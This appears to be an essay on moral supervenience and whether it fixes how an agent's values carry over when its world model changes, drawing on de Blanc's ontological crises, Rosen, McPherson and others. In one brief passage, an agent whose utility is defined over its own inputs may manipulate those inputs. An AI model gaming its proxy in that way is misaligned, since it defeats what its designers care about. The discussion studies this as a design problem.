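# Moral supervenience and changes of world model: does it fix how values carry over?

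## Changing world models and the appeal to moral supervenience

Moral supervenience is the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one lie was wrong and another was permissible, something else must distinguish them, such as who heard the lie, what the liar knew or what came of it. Most moral philosophers accept some version of the thesis, including many who disagree about most other things.

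The thesis may be useful outside the debates in which philosophers developed it. An agent may form values in the terms it uses to describe the world, then find that those terms were wrong or too crude. It then has to work out what its old values mean in the new terms. Someone who believes in objective moral facts may hope that supervenience settles this, because the moral facts depend on how the world is, and changing the terms doesn't change the world.

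### World models and ontological crises

A world model, or ontology, is the set of entities, properties and states that an agent uses to describe the world. Human world models have changed considerably, and *Science-Informed Normativity* (Ngo, 2022) illustrates several kinds of change. People once explained fire and disease by spirits and curses, then by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria. Some old concepts, such as absolute space and time, survive as approximations. Other concepts, such as dark matter, were simply added.

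An agent's values can depend on its world model. Decision theorists often represent these values by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. The world model supplies the list of states. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) examines the problem that arises when an agent replaces this list. One of his examples is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In the classical model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent can evaluate a state by checking how the atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent still has its goal but can no longer tell which states satisfy it.

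An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces the world model in which it stated its values, so that the values are no longer well defined. Stating a goal precisely does not prevent this. The LessWrong entry *Ontology Identification* describes an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Few goals are more precise, but the agent's representation of carbon atoms may still change.

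De Blanc considered avoiding the problem by defining the utility function over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes lies behind them. He found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in its environment, and its inputs are only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate. Much the same holds for people. A parent wants her child to be safe, and would not be satisfied with only the impression that the child is safe.

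The agent instead needs a value translation, which restates its old values in the terms of the new model. De Blanc offered a procedure that does this for a simple class of models by mapping the states of the new model back onto those of the old.

People face the same difficulty, although it rarely feels like a crisis. The everyday human world model contains a self, other people and a lot of inert matter, all as basic objects. It represents pain as a kind of label on a person, with a magnitude, and human values take such labels as input. A physicist could describe the same world as a list of particles with positions and velocities. None of those particles has a pain label, and nobody can yet say exactly which patterns of particle movement make up a pain.

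Selfishness raises a similar puzzle. In the everyday model, an agent can be selfish by treating the object labelled "me" differently from the rest. In a model that contains only particles, no object has that label, so the agent would need a detailed description of its own physical make-up before it could favour itself.

In practice, people keep their everyday model and their values instead of translating those values into a new model, and they bring in physics or neurology for particular problems. This works well enough in familiar cases. It already works less well for deciding when a fetus begins to feel pain or which animals feel pain, and it would give little guidance about a mind with a great many copies, or about several minds that have merged with no clear boundary between them.

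A more familiar example is a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that came from a religious view of life may stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild them. It is unclear how severe this case is. Removing God from a world model that also contains the self, other people and matter changes only one entry, and someone who cared about her neighbours as well as God can go on caring about her neighbours. But if she derived every duty from the premise that people ought to do what God wants, she has lost her only premise. She could preserve her old moral judgements by adopting the rule that people ought to do what God would want if he existed, but it is hard to see what authority that rule would have.

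As that case suggests, an agent in a crisis usually has more than one translation open to it. Suppose, as Arbital's online reference article *Rescuing the utility function* does, that humans valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They could decide that heat does not exist, only moving particles, and stop caring. Or they could decide that heat is real and consists of moving particles, and value those. *Rescuing the utility function* defends the second response as a default, on the principle that whatever a valued thing turns out to consist of should inherit its value. But it concedes that an agent that has dropped warmth altogether and one that values kinetic energy are both internally consistent, so coherence alone cannot determine which of them a confused agent should become.

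Ngo gives a more realistic case, in which two people refuse to coerce others even when this disadvantages them. Each then comes to think of a person as a collection of subagents, one concerned with career, another with relationships, another with morality. They consider whether the moral subagent is coercing the others when it uses guilt to make them comply. One decides that it isn't and carries on as before, while the other decides that it is and lets her conscience pressure her less. Their values were almost the same at first and now differ, though neither person has obviously made a mistake. In Ngo's example of convergence, an egoist who comes to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree may start to care about people who are partly him, which brings him closer to a utilitarian.

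### Moral realism and supervenience

Ngo uses "moral realism" for the expectation that reasonable translations will converge on a few outcomes, or perhaps one. Philosophers ordinarily use the term for the claim that there are moral facts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* adds that these facts are objective and independent of anyone's mind. A realist in this sense can think that the two opponents of coercion disagree about something, and that at most one of them is right, even if their views never converge.

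Moral realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Moral naturalists hold that they are natural facts. "Natural" is hard to define. On a minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, natural facts are those known scientifically, but philosophers dispute which methods count as scientific. Moral non-naturalists hold that moral properties or truths are irreducible to natural ones. Very roughly, according to the encyclopedia's entry *Moral Non-Naturalism*, they take moral philosophy to be autonomous from the natural sciences. G. E. Moore is the standard example, though he later admitted that his early attempts to explain in what sense goodness was non-natural were untenable.

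The difference matters for translation. If badness is a natural property, the inquiry that replaces the old world model might also reveal what badness is in the new model's terms. A non-naturalist cannot rely on this, and has more reason to look for some other link between moral facts and other facts.

Supervenience looks like such a link. It is, roughly, the thesis that there can be no moral difference without some other difference. Tristram McPherson's *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces it with the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched the first in the amount stolen, the method, the trust customers had placed in the manager, what he did with the money, and every short- and long-term consequence of the theft.

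The properties held fixed in such a comparison are called the base properties. The term is a placeholder, because philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say which properties it should cover. Supervenience is only the claim that the moral facts never vary unless the base facts do, and it does not explain this covariation.

### The supervenience proposal

The realist's hope can now take the form of an argument, the supervenience proposal.

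(A) Moral facts supervene on base facts. So one function runs from complete base descriptions to moral facts.

(B) The old and the new world model describe the same base facts.

(C) So a situation has the same value whichever model describes it.

(D) So the correct value translation is the one that agrees with the function.

The function in premise A is the base-to-value function. Its input is a complete description of the base facts about a situation, and its output is the moral facts about that situation. Calling it a function means that the same input never yields two different outputs. The supervenience has to be strong, meaning that any two possible things alike in all base properties are alike morally, even if they are in different possible worlds.

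In *Levels*, List (2019) gives a formal picture that suits both A and B. He treats a level of description, such as the physical or the psychological, as a set of possible worlds, each of which fully specifies the facts at that level. One level supervenes on another when a mapping takes each lower-level world to exactly one higher-level world. For example, the physical facts about a flask of water fix its chemical facts. If an old and a new world model were related as two such levels, a mapping would connect their states, and the moral facts might form another level above them.

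Suppose a child burns her hand. In the everyday model she is in severe pain, and that is bad. In the physical model a very large number of particles move in a certain pattern. By B, these are two descriptions of one event. By C, the event is equally bad under both. By D, a translation that gave the particle pattern a value of zero because particles do not feel pain would be a mistake. The proposal is attractive because it seems to rule out this response, which coherence alone could not rule out.

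A realist barely needs supervenience to account for the burn alone. If there is an objective fact about how bad that one event is, a new description cannot make it better or worse, and saying so requires no thesis about possible worlds. Supervenience is needed because an agent has to compare outcomes that have not happened. A translation must cover every state that the new model allows, including states that the old model never distinguished and that nobody imagined. The base-to-value function, if it exists, covers all of these states.

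Each step is open to challenge. Premise A requires a form of supervenience strong enough to yield a single function, and an account of what the base facts are; the next two sections examine these requirements. Premise B looks harmless when the new model merely adds detail, but less so when the old one contained things that do not exist, such as God or phlogiston. The section on coarse and fine descriptions tests it. The section on Derek Parfit and Mark Johnston concerns C. They disagreed about whether, when one fact consists in others, its value must lie in those lower-level facts. Multiple realizability, the possibility that many different lower-level properties can each give rise to the same higher-level property, is a problem for D, since a translation might have to cover an endless variety of physical patterns. The sections on David Enoch and on Parfit's non-naturalism return to A and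 examine why there should be such a function at all if moral truths are irreducible. The last test before the conclusion is again of D, from the position of someone who has to do the translating.

### Existence, identification and discovery

The proposal is easy to accept too quickly because it can conflate three questions: whether a correct translation exists, whether supervenience identifies it, and whether anyone can find it.

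Whether a correct translation exists depends heavily on what "correct" means. The base-to-value function makes no reference to what the agent used to value. Suppose a man, in his everyday model, cared about his own pain and nobody else's. A translation faithful to his values would carry that indifference over into the language of particles. If other people's pain is bad, a translation that agrees with the function would not. A translation can be true to both the agent and the moral facts only where the agent's old values were right. Premises A to C support reading "correct" as true to the moral facts, and they don't help an agent that wants to preserve its values, whatever they were.

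Even if the function exists, supervenience does not determine which function it is. A utilitarian who thinks that acts are right when they maximise happiness has one function from base facts to moral facts, and a Kantian who thinks that acts are right when they satisfy the categorical imperative has another. Both functions are consistent with supervenience, which excludes only translations that treat two situations differently when they are alike in every base respect. Many rival translations meet that condition.

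List adds a selection function to the descriptive facts to settle what is obligatory and permissible. This function assigns to each world the set of worlds that are permissible relative to it. The descriptive facts settle every "ought" if the function is held fixed, but not otherwise. The normative therefore supervenes on the descriptive only relative to a selection function, unless only one such function is possible.

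List associates that case with naturalism, which is slightly at odds with the ethics literature, where philosophers often take supervenience to be obvious and uncontroversial. Gideon Rosen calls it "the least controversial thesis in metaethics" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). List does allow for a weaker non-naturalism that accepts supervenience, and a non-naturalist of that sort could say that moral truths are irreducible but only one selection function is possible. However, the claim that only one is possible doesn't identify it.

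The remaining problem is how to discover the function. J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are objective moral facts, asked what people mean by "because" when they call an act wrong because it is cruel, and how they know that the connection holds. McPherson regards these questions as a research agenda more than an argument, which seems fair, since Mackie did not show that realists have no answer. The questions are still pressing for a translator, because the function takes complete base descriptions as input, and no agent has one. The translator also has to learn the function's outputs, presumably from judgements about particular cases, and the judgements people already have belong to the everyday model they are trying to replace. Someone who does not know whether anything that happens in an insect's nervous system is bad for the insect could accept all four premises and remain just as unsure.

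## What moral supervenience says and how strong it must be

Premise A of the supervenience proposal requires a single function from complete base descriptions to moral facts. "Supervenience" refers to a family of theses, some of which are too weak to imply that such a function exists.

The differences between them concern possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. It includes an answer to every question, such as how many stars there are and whether the Turks captured Constantinople in 1453. The actual world is one possible world.

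### Weak, strong and global supervenience

For any act, person or state of affairs x in a world w, let B(x, w) be the complete list of x's base properties in w, and M(x, w) the complete list of its moral properties. In this notation, the definitions in Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett's *Supervenience* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) are as follows.

*Weak supervenience* is the claim that, for every world w and any x and y in w, if B(x, w) = B(y, w), then M(x, w) = M(y, w).

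*Strong supervenience:* for any worlds w and v, any x in w and any y in v, if B(x, w) = B(y, v), then M(x, w) = M(y, v).

*Global supervenience* is the thesis that any two worlds with the same world-wide pattern of base properties have the same world-wide pattern of moral properties.

Weak supervenience compares things only within the same world, while strong supervenience also compares things in different worlds. Tristram McPherson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a utilitarian world, where utilitarianism is true, and a Kantian world, where right acts are those that satisfy the categorical imperative. The categorical imperative requires, roughly, that one could will everyone to act on the same principle.

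Suppose a man breaks a promise to a friend because this will make people happier on the whole, and his act fails Kant's test. The act is right in a utilitarian world and wrong in a Kantian one, even if the man, the friend, the promise and all the consequences are exactly the same in both. Weak supervenience allows both worlds to be possible, because neither contains two acts that are alike in base properties but morally different. Strong supervenience allows at most one of them to be possible.

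Accepting only weak supervenience can look arbitrary, because it allows two broken promises with the same base properties to differ morally if they are in different worlds, but not if they are in the same one. Simon Blackburn asked what explains this "ban on mixed worlds", and argued that moral realists would struggle to answer.

A comparison from McLaughlin and Bennett suggests how a realist might explain weak supervenience without strong supervenience. If two people in the same world assert exactly the same propositions, either both have asserted something true or neither has. Someone in another world could make the same assertions and get everything wrong, because the facts there are different. So whether someone has asserted anything true supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on what they assert. A realist could say that moral laws play the part of the facts. If it is a law throughout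 one world that acts are right when they maximise happiness, then no two acts in that world can be alike in base properties and differ in rightness, whatever the laws are elsewhere.

Mark Moyer has argued that weak and strong supervenience are equivalent for intrinsic properties, which are, roughly, those a thing has regardless of its surroundings. He assumes that for any two things in any two worlds, there is a third world that contains an intrinsic duplicate of each. Suppose that badness is intrinsic to pain, and that a certain pain is bad in one world while its exact duplicate in another world isn't. By Moyer's assumption, a third world contains duplicates of both, and one would be bad and the other not, which weak supervenience rules out. So anyone who accepts weak supervenience but thinks that the badness of pain varies between worlds has to say either that badness is not intrinsic to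 pain or that Moyer's assumption is false.

Many philosophers prefer strong supervenience for a reason that McPherson traces to Henry Sidgwick. People have to accept some brute accidents in the physical world, such as the initial conditions of the universe, but they are much less willing to accept that cruelty merely happens to be wrong in our world. If utilitarianism were true in some worlds and Kantianism in others, with nothing to explain the difference, the most basic moral truths would be brute accidents too.

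### From strong supervenience to a single function

The base-to-value function follows from strong supervenience in four steps.

1. Let D be the set of complete base descriptions that at least one possible thing satisfies.

2. Take any description d in D. Some thing x in some world w satisfies it, so B(x, w) = d. Let f(d) be M(x, w), the moral properties of that thing.

3. Something else might satisfy d as well, say y in world v. If step 2 had used y, then f(d) would have been M(y, v). But B(x, w) and B(y, v) are both d, so by strong supervenience M(x, w) = M(y, v), and the choice of example makes no difference.

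4. So f gives exactly one output for each description in D, and M(x, w) = f(B(x, w)) for every possible thing x.

Conversely, if such an f exists, then any two possible things with the same base description have the same moral properties, which is strong supervenience.

Step 3 fails if only weak supervenience holds and y is in a different world from x. Weak supervenience gives each world its own function. A utilitarian world's function maps the happiness-maximising broken promise to "right" and a Kantian world's function maps it to "wrong", so someone with a complete base description of the act would still need to know which function to apply.

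Some philosophers instead define strong supervenience as the claim that whenever a thing has a moral property F, it has some base property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. McLaughlin and Bennett point out that this is a stronger claim. Suppose the only base properties are causing harm and intending harm, and an act is wicked just when it has both. Two acts alike in both respects cannot differ in wickedness, but neither property guarantees wickedness by itself. The two versions are equivalent if we count the whole base description, including what the thing lacks, as a single property. The function already takes whole descriptions, so the proposal can work with the less demanding version.

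The function f can exist without being simple. As McPherson notes, strong supervenience can hold even if no rule for wrongness is shorter than an infinitely long list of complete descriptions. It is also compatible with the principle that everyone ought always to do what one particular person wants.

Some descriptions also have no output, because a description that no possible thing satisfies falls outside D. This could matter to an agent that is still working out what is possible, since some of the states it takes seriously may turn out to be impossible.

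### How much a base description has to include

On most moral theories, the base description of an act must cover more than the act itself. Whether a man breaks a promise, for example, depends on what he said earlier, and whether he maximises happiness depends on everything that happens afterwards.

Such dependence is common outside morality. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on supervenience uses the example of a US dollar bill. The shapes on the paper supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but whether the paper is a dollar also depends on who printed it and where, because a counterfeit could have the same ink in the same places.

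A formal argument by Paull and Sider, adapted here to a moral case, shows that strong supervenience can fail when a base description leaves out relations. Suppose the base list has only two properties, "eats the last of the food" and "is starving", and a person acts wrongly just when she eats the last of the food while someone else is starving. In one world, Ann eats the last of the food and Ben is starving. In another, Carl eats the last of the food and nobody else exists. Ann and Carl have the same properties on the list, but she acts wrongly and he doesn't, so strong supervenience fails. Global supervenience still holds, because the two worlds have different patterns of base properties: only the first contains a starving person. Adding the relational property "is in a world where someone else is starving" to the list restores strong supervenience.

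It is hard to say in advance where to stop adding relations. Roberts (2018), in *Why Believe in Normative Supervenience?*, holds that a supervenience thesis should be neutral between moral theories, and so must allow that what makes an act wrong could include the base properties of the entire world around it. She has in mind a view she calls radical holism, on which the features that make one act wrong may not make another wrong, and may even make it right. Causing pain, for example, seems to count against a punch but not against a nurse's injection. If every feature can change its moral significance in this way, and the change can depend on any other feature, then any description of less than the whole world might leave out something morally relevant.

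A complete base description of an act may then amount to a description of the whole world with the act's location marked. If so, weak supervenience rules out very little. Except in worlds with perfect symmetries, two acts in one world would almost never have the same complete description, because each occupies a different place in the whole, so nearly all the interesting comparisons are between acts in different worlds.

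This is less of a burden than it sounds for an agent with a utility function over whole states of the world, because the agent ranks complete worlds anyway. Global supervenience, which strong supervenience entails, might be enough for such an agent, but it has several versions. The strong version requires that any one-to-one pairing of two worlds' inhabitants that preserves base properties also preserves moral properties. A weaker version requires only that if some pairing preserves base properties, then some pairing, perhaps a different one, preserves moral properties. It therefore allows a symmetrical world in which two people act in exactly the same way and only one acts wrongly. A translation that has to yield moral verdicts on particular acts and people needs the strong version.

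### Covariation and grounding

Even strong supervenience does not explain the covariation. Blackburn wrote that supervenience is "usually quite uninteresting by itself", and that the interesting question is why it holds.

Supervenience can hold even without dependence. Every property supervenes on itself, and a circle's area and radius supervene on each other, though they can't each determine the other. That 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether someone called Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today, because the sum can't differ at all and so can't differ without a difference in the T-shirt.

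For these reasons many philosophers now describe dependence in terms of grounding. One fact grounds another when the second obtains in virtue of the first, as a table is solid in virtue of how its atoms hang together. Philosophers usually take grounding to be asymmetric, so that if the pain grounds the badness, the badness does not ground the pain, and irreflexive, so that nothing grounds itself. In *Metaphysical Dependence*, Rosen (2010) proposed "in an experimental spirit" that philosophers use the language of grounding alongside that of necessity and supervenience and see whether it helped.

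Grounding is often suggested as the explanation of moral supervenience. If an act is wrong in virtue of certain base facts, and those facts necessitate its wrongness, then any other act with the same base facts is wrong too. Roberts adds that even someone who identifies badness with painfulness can say that an act is bad because it is painful. A complete explanation might also need a moral principle, such as "pain is bad", a possibility that will matter for Enoch's account.

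The distinction matters for translation. The complete base description of the child who burnt her hand includes her injury and distress, but also the colour of the kitchen walls and the position of Jupiter. The function takes the whole description as input and returns "bad", which doesn't show that the distress was relevant and the walls were not. Only a claim about what the badness depends on could show that, and a translator would need such claims to get from the burns she has already judged to cases that differ from them in many ways.

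### Conceptual, metaphysical and normative necessity

Supervenience theses are about what cannot happen, and McPherson uses examples to distinguish several meanings of "cannot". It is conceptually necessary that all bachelors are unmarried, because the concepts involved are enough to make it true. On the usual view, it is metaphysically necessary that gold atoms contain 79 protons, because this follows from what gold is. It is not conceptually necessary, since people had the concept of gold long before anyone had heard of protons. It is nomically necessary that nothing travels faster than light, meaning that this follows from the laws of nature. And if "pain is bad" is a basic moral law, it may have its own kind of necessity, called normative necessity, which relates to moral laws as nomic necessity relates to the laws of nature.

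The most common view is that moral supervenience is a conceptual truth. R. M. Hare defended this view by arguing that if somebody called one act right and another wrong, but insisted that they were exactly alike in every other respect, listeners would suspect that he did not understand the words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the listeners may assume confusion only out of charity when a claim seems so obviously false. Confusion is a much less plausible explanation when a philosopher denies supervenience and gives arguments.

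Combining conceptual necessity with strong supervenience also raises a technical difficulty. If both occurrences of "necessarily" in the version with F and G are conceptual, then every wrong act must have some base property from which its wrongness follows as a matter of concepts alone. Whenever a utilitarian and a Kantian disagreed about such an act, one of them would be misusing language, which is hard to believe. Hare and Blackburn appear to have accepted only weak conceptual supervenience, perhaps for this reason.

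A mixed thesis avoids the difficulty. It says that it is a conceptual truth that, for every moral property a thing has, some base property metaphysically necessitates it, but that we cannot learn from the concepts alone which base property that is. This suits the supervenience proposal well, because a competent speaker could know that a base-to-value function exists without knowing what it is.

Roberts doubts even the mixed thesis. If someone asks why an act was wrong, the answer may be that it was cruel. It was cruel because it was a gratuitous harm to an innocent person. It was gratuitous because nothing justified it, and the person was innocent because he had done nothing wrong. Every answer so far contains another moral or evaluative term. Roberts argues that nothing in moral concepts guarantees that such a chain ends in plain descriptions, though people may usually expect it to. She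 accepts that supervenience could still be true, and argues only that one cannot establish it by reflecting on concepts.

The proposal doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. If strong supervenience holds with metaphysical necessity, the function exists, whether or not denying supervenience is a conceptual mistake. McPherson and Plunkett's *Supervenience and the Autonomy of Essence* (2024) uses a thesis of this kind. A more serious challenge comes from philosophers who deny that the function holds with metaphysical necessity.

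### Whether the function could have been different

Anandi Hattiangadi argues against strong supervenience by appealing to what people can conceive. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept a complete description of the natural facts about the actual world, including everything that anyone does, feels and intends, and still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. At least one of them is mistaken, but neither is incoherent. So it is conceivable that utilitarianism is true given exactly these natural facts, and also conceivable that Kantianism is. Conceivability is generally a good guide to possibility. If both combinations are possible, then two worlds can be alike in every natural respect and differ morally.

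Hardly anyone can imagine a world in which Hitler did everything he actually did and was a moral paragon. Alison Hills suggests that this is because people find imagining it distasteful. When the stakes are lower, as with a lie told out of kindness, people can easily imagine the act being permissible or being wrong.

McPherson replies with an analogy. He cannot remember the atomic number of plutonium, so he can conceive of plutonium atoms with 100 protons and of ones with 110. He does not conclude that both are possible, because he believes that if any plutonium atom has 100 protons, all possible ones do. In the same way, someone can conceive of utilitarianism being true, and then of Kantianism being true, without supposing that two possible worlds could be alike in every base respect but differ in which theory is true.

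The analogy works as a reply to her argument as it stands, but it depends on the belief that the number of protons is part of what plutonium is. A naturalist can say something similar about goodness. A non-naturalist, who takes goodness to be irreducible, has more trouble doing so.

Gideon Rosen's argument exploits this trouble. It starts from Kit Fine's account of metaphysical necessity, on which every such necessity follows from essences, that is, from truths about what things are. Water is necessarily a compound, for example, because being H₂O is what it is to be water. Vogelmann (2023), in *Robust Ethical Realism, Necessary Truths and the Miracle of Morality*, sets out the steps. List every possible wrong act, with the complete non-normative description of each: D₁, D₂ and so on. If strong supervenience is true, then

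□∀x (x is wrong ↔ (D₁(x) ∨ D₂(x) ∨ …)).

In words, it is necessary that an act is wrong if and only if it satisfies one of the listed descriptions. On Fine's account, this necessity must follow from the essences of some things. Rosen argues that it must follow from the essence of wrongness in particular, which would supply a definition of wrongness in wholly non-normative terms. Such a definition would make naturalism true, so a non-naturalist who accepts Fine's account has to give up strong metaphysical supervenience.

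Vogelmann does not regard this as a proof. A non-naturalist could reject Fine's account of necessity or Rosen's account of definition. She could also say that the essences of several moral properties together fix when each applies, although none of them has a non-normative definition. Rosen finds this last possibility bizarre. Still, the argument makes it harder for non-naturalists to assume strong supervenience without defending it.

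Rosen, who is sympathetic to non-naturalism, keeps the view and weakens supervenience. In *What Is Normative Necessity?* he proposes that moral facts supervene on natural facts with normative necessity, which he defines using counterfactuals. A proposition p is normatively necessary in a world w if p is true in w and, for every wholly non-normative proposition q, it is true in w that if q had been true, p would still have been true. If "pain is bad" is normatively necessary, then pain would have been bad whatever anyone had done or thought, and whatever the laws of nature had been. But there may still be a remote possible world, like ours in every non-moral respect, where pain isn't bad.

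Ordinary moral thinking seems to need no more than this. Vogelmann compares it with asking whether a human could jump ten metres into the air. People answer "no" without asking which possible world the jumper is in because they hold the actual laws of nature fixed, so their answer doesn't show that those laws are metaphysically necessary. Moral philosophers who test a principle against imaginary cases can likewise hold the actual moral principles fixed. Rosen adds that intuitions about worlds with other moral principles may be untrustworthy because those worlds are so distant, and that people may mistake a normative impossibility for a metaphysical one.

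James Dreier objects that Rosen's view permits an especially bad form of moral luck. If the moral principles could have been different while everything else stayed the same, then a parent's love for her child might have been evil or morally indifferent. It is hard to believe that her love is good merely by luck. Rosen can soften the objection by replying that, unlike a drunk driver who happens to meet no pedestrians, the parent was never at risk, because nothing she or anyone else could have done would have made her love evil. But the objection doesn't assume that anyone could change the principles, and people who share Sidgwick's dislike of brute moral accidents will still be troubled by it.

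Vogelmann raises a related worry. If moral truths are contingent, then persons might not have been valuable, and they also might not have existed, yet they both exist and are valuable. He compares accepting this match without explanation to thinking that human beings appeared on Earth fully formed and that the planet happened to suit them. The comparison works only if the match is improbable, and it isn't obvious how to assign probabilities to moral principles.

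The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bart Streumer's *Standing Up for Supervenience* (2024) and Matt Bedke's *Moral Contingency and Moral Supervenience* (2025) among further discussions of Rosen's view.

### Which strength the proposal needs

The supervenience proposal may not depend on how this dispute is settled. An agent that changes its world model learns something about which world is actual. When de Blanc's agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, it stays in the same world and describes it better. Strong supervenience involves comparing different possible worlds, and it is not obvious that the agent needs to do that.

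For things that actually happen, weak supervenience is enough, since it yields one function for the actual world.

Weak supervenience is not enough for choosing between options. Suppose a parent is deciding whether to put a guard in front of the stove. If she does, the child will be safe, and if she doesn't, the child will burn her hand. At most one of these outcomes will be actual, so the parent has to compare different possible worlds. Weak supervenience allows each world to have its own function, so burns could be bad in worlds where the guard is in place and not bad in worlds where it is missing. The parent could know everything about burns in the actual world and still have no reason to fit the guard.

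Strong supervenience excludes this because it gives every world the same function. Normative necessity excludes it too. "The parent leaves the stove unguarded" is a wholly non-normative proposition, so if the moral principles are normatively necessary, they would still have held if the parent had left the stove unguarded, and the burn would still have been bad. The same is true of any other option, because agents choose between courses of action, not between moral principles.

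The derivation given earlier still works if we restrict it to worlds where the actual moral principles hold. The resulting function covers every possible base description, meaning every complete non-normative description that a possible world could satisfy, just as it would under strong supervenience. By Rosen's definition, if any such description had been true, the actual principles would still have held. So at least one world that satisfies the description has the actual principles, and the function can take its output from that world. Rosen does give up the claim that no other function holds in any other world.

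Nomic necessity would be a riskier basis, because it would guarantee the function only under the actual laws of nature. An agent that was wrong about those laws could not assume that the same function applied to the states its old physics allowed. Changes of world model often involve discovering such an error. Rosen's definition covers these changes, because the laws of nature are among the non-normative facts it allows to vary.

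Premise A can therefore be the weaker claim that, given the actual moral principles, one function maps complete base descriptions to moral facts. In List's terms, many selection functions might be possible, but the agent would need only the one that holds in its own world.

This leaves out one kind of comparison. Before settling on a new model, an agent may ask what follows if the world *turns out* to be quantum, which is different from asking what would have followed if the world *had been* quantum. Rosen's definition concerns the second question, so it does not stop an agent from thinking that utilitarianism is true if physics is classical and Kantianism is true if physics is quantum. Such an agent would treat an experiment with electrons as evidence about whether to keep promises.

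The agent could accept strong supervenience and still have the same strange beliefs. Strong supervenience implies that at most one of the two moral theories is possible, but the agent doesn't know which, just as McPherson doesn't know the atomic number of plutonium. The agent's mistake is to treat the behaviour of electrons as evidence about promises, and a thesis about what is possible, however strong, doesn't correct a mistake about evidence.

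## Which facts the moral facts depend on

Premise B of the supervenience proposal is that the old and the new world model describe the same base facts. Checking this requires knowing which facts those are, and "base" has so far been a placeholder. Philosophers have suggested several definitions, but in 2009 Nicholas Sturgeon, a moral naturalist, argued that each of the usual ones conflicts with some view that a sensible philosopher might hold.

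A supervenience thesis with a small base is stronger than one with a large base. If the base contains only ten properties, any two things alike in those ten must be alike morally, however much they differ in other ways. A thesis with a small base would be very useful to a translator, but it is also easier to refute.

### Natural properties

Most discussions put the natural properties in the supervenience base. Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, describes a common account on which a property is natural if it would figure in an ideal empirical science or reduces to properties that would.

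The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits James Klagge with the standard counterexample, which appeals to supernatural beings. Suppose two worlds contain the same particles in the same places and have the same human history. Each also contains two gods who have no effect on anything physical. The gods are kind to each other in the first world, but one torments the other in the second. The second world is worse, but its scientists would find nothing to distinguish it from the first.

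Ridge gives a case closer to human concerns. Two worlds could be alike in all natural respects but differ in whether death is the end or leads to another life. That difference could give people in the two worlds different reasons to act.

Strong supervenience covers all possible worlds, so both cases need only the possibility of gods or an afterlife, not their existence. Someone who is sure that our world contains nothing supernatural, but allows that other possible worlds might, still has to give up the natural base.

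Some philosophers think that if God is possible at all, he exists in every possible world and has the same character in each. McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, points out that a theist who holds this view can consistently hold that worlds never differ morally without differing naturally. This doesn't help with a being like Zeus, who might exist in some worlds and not in others. McPherson can think of only one reason to call Zeus impossible, which is that the philosophers' God exists and his nature excludes Zeus.

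Pruss (2011) imagines an agent with no energy, no charge and no position in space or time, who nonetheless has moral properties. He uses the example to argue that moral properties are not identical with natural ones, but it also challenges supervenience. Two such agents would be naturally alike, since neither would have any natural properties, yet one could be kind and the other cruel. Pruss suggests a reply to his own argument, which is that a property might be natural in one thing and not in another, as being a cause might be natural in a physical event but not in a supernatural being. If so, no single list of natural properties would apply to everything.

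The obvious repair is to let supernatural properties into the base.

### Non-moral properties and all properties

A base of non-moral properties would include the gods and the afterlife, but Sturgeon objects to it with an argument about pleasure. Some philosophers are attracted to the view that goodness just is pleasantness, which would make pleasantness a moral property. Some philosophers also think that pleasantness is metaphysically basic, so that nothing else fixes how pleasant an experience is. Anyone who accepts both views has to allow that two worlds could differ only in how much pleasantness they contain. Those worlds would differ morally without any non-moral difference.

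Few people accept both views, and Ridge concedes that identifying value with pleasantness may not be very plausible. But philosophers want to appeal to supervenience before settling what goodness is, so the thesis should not rule out a theory of goodness by how it labels the base.

The objection need not worry someone translating values from one world model to another. The two worlds differ in how pleasant people's experiences are, and any sensible description of them would include that. The thesis fails only because the word "non-moral" excludes pleasantness from the facts it covers.

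If the base includes every property, even moral ones, the supervenience thesis is trivial, because any moral difference is itself a difference in the base.

Atiq (2020), in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*, shows that a base can also be trivial in a less obvious way. Suppose it excludes moral properties but includes the property of being Fred in the actual world. Then only Fred matches Fred in all base respects, and he cannot be both good and not good, so he could never be part of a counterexample. In the thought experiments that make people believe in supervenience, however, we imagine that Fred and Bob have had the same experiences, have the same dispositions and have performed the same actions, and we consider whether Fred could be a good person and Bob not. This tests supervenience only if two different people can be alike in all base respects.

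Atiq therefore requires the base properties to be repeatable, meaning that if one thing has such a property, something else could have had it. This excludes being Fred but allows being a kick that lands on Fred, because many acts could have that property. It also allows being the author of *Waverley*, because somebody other than Walter Scott might have written it. Being wrong is repeatable too, so supervenience on all repeatable properties would still be trivial. The requirement therefore has to be combined with some other restriction.

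Repeatability matters for the selfish agent of the first section, who wanted to favour the object labelled "me". If the base properties are repeatable, the base-to-value function gives his pain the same value as the pain of an exact duplicate in exactly similar circumstances. Atiq considers the objection that people have special duties to themselves. He replies that such a duty can depend on being a person with interests, as other people are too, rather than on who someone is.

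### Descriptive predicates

Frank Jackson defines the base in terms of language. People can usually tell evaluative predicates, such as "is right" and "is virtuous", from descriptive ones, such as "is round" and "is a badger". Jackson's thesis is that if two possible states are alike in every property that descriptive predicates pick out, nobody can use evaluative predicates to state a difference between them.

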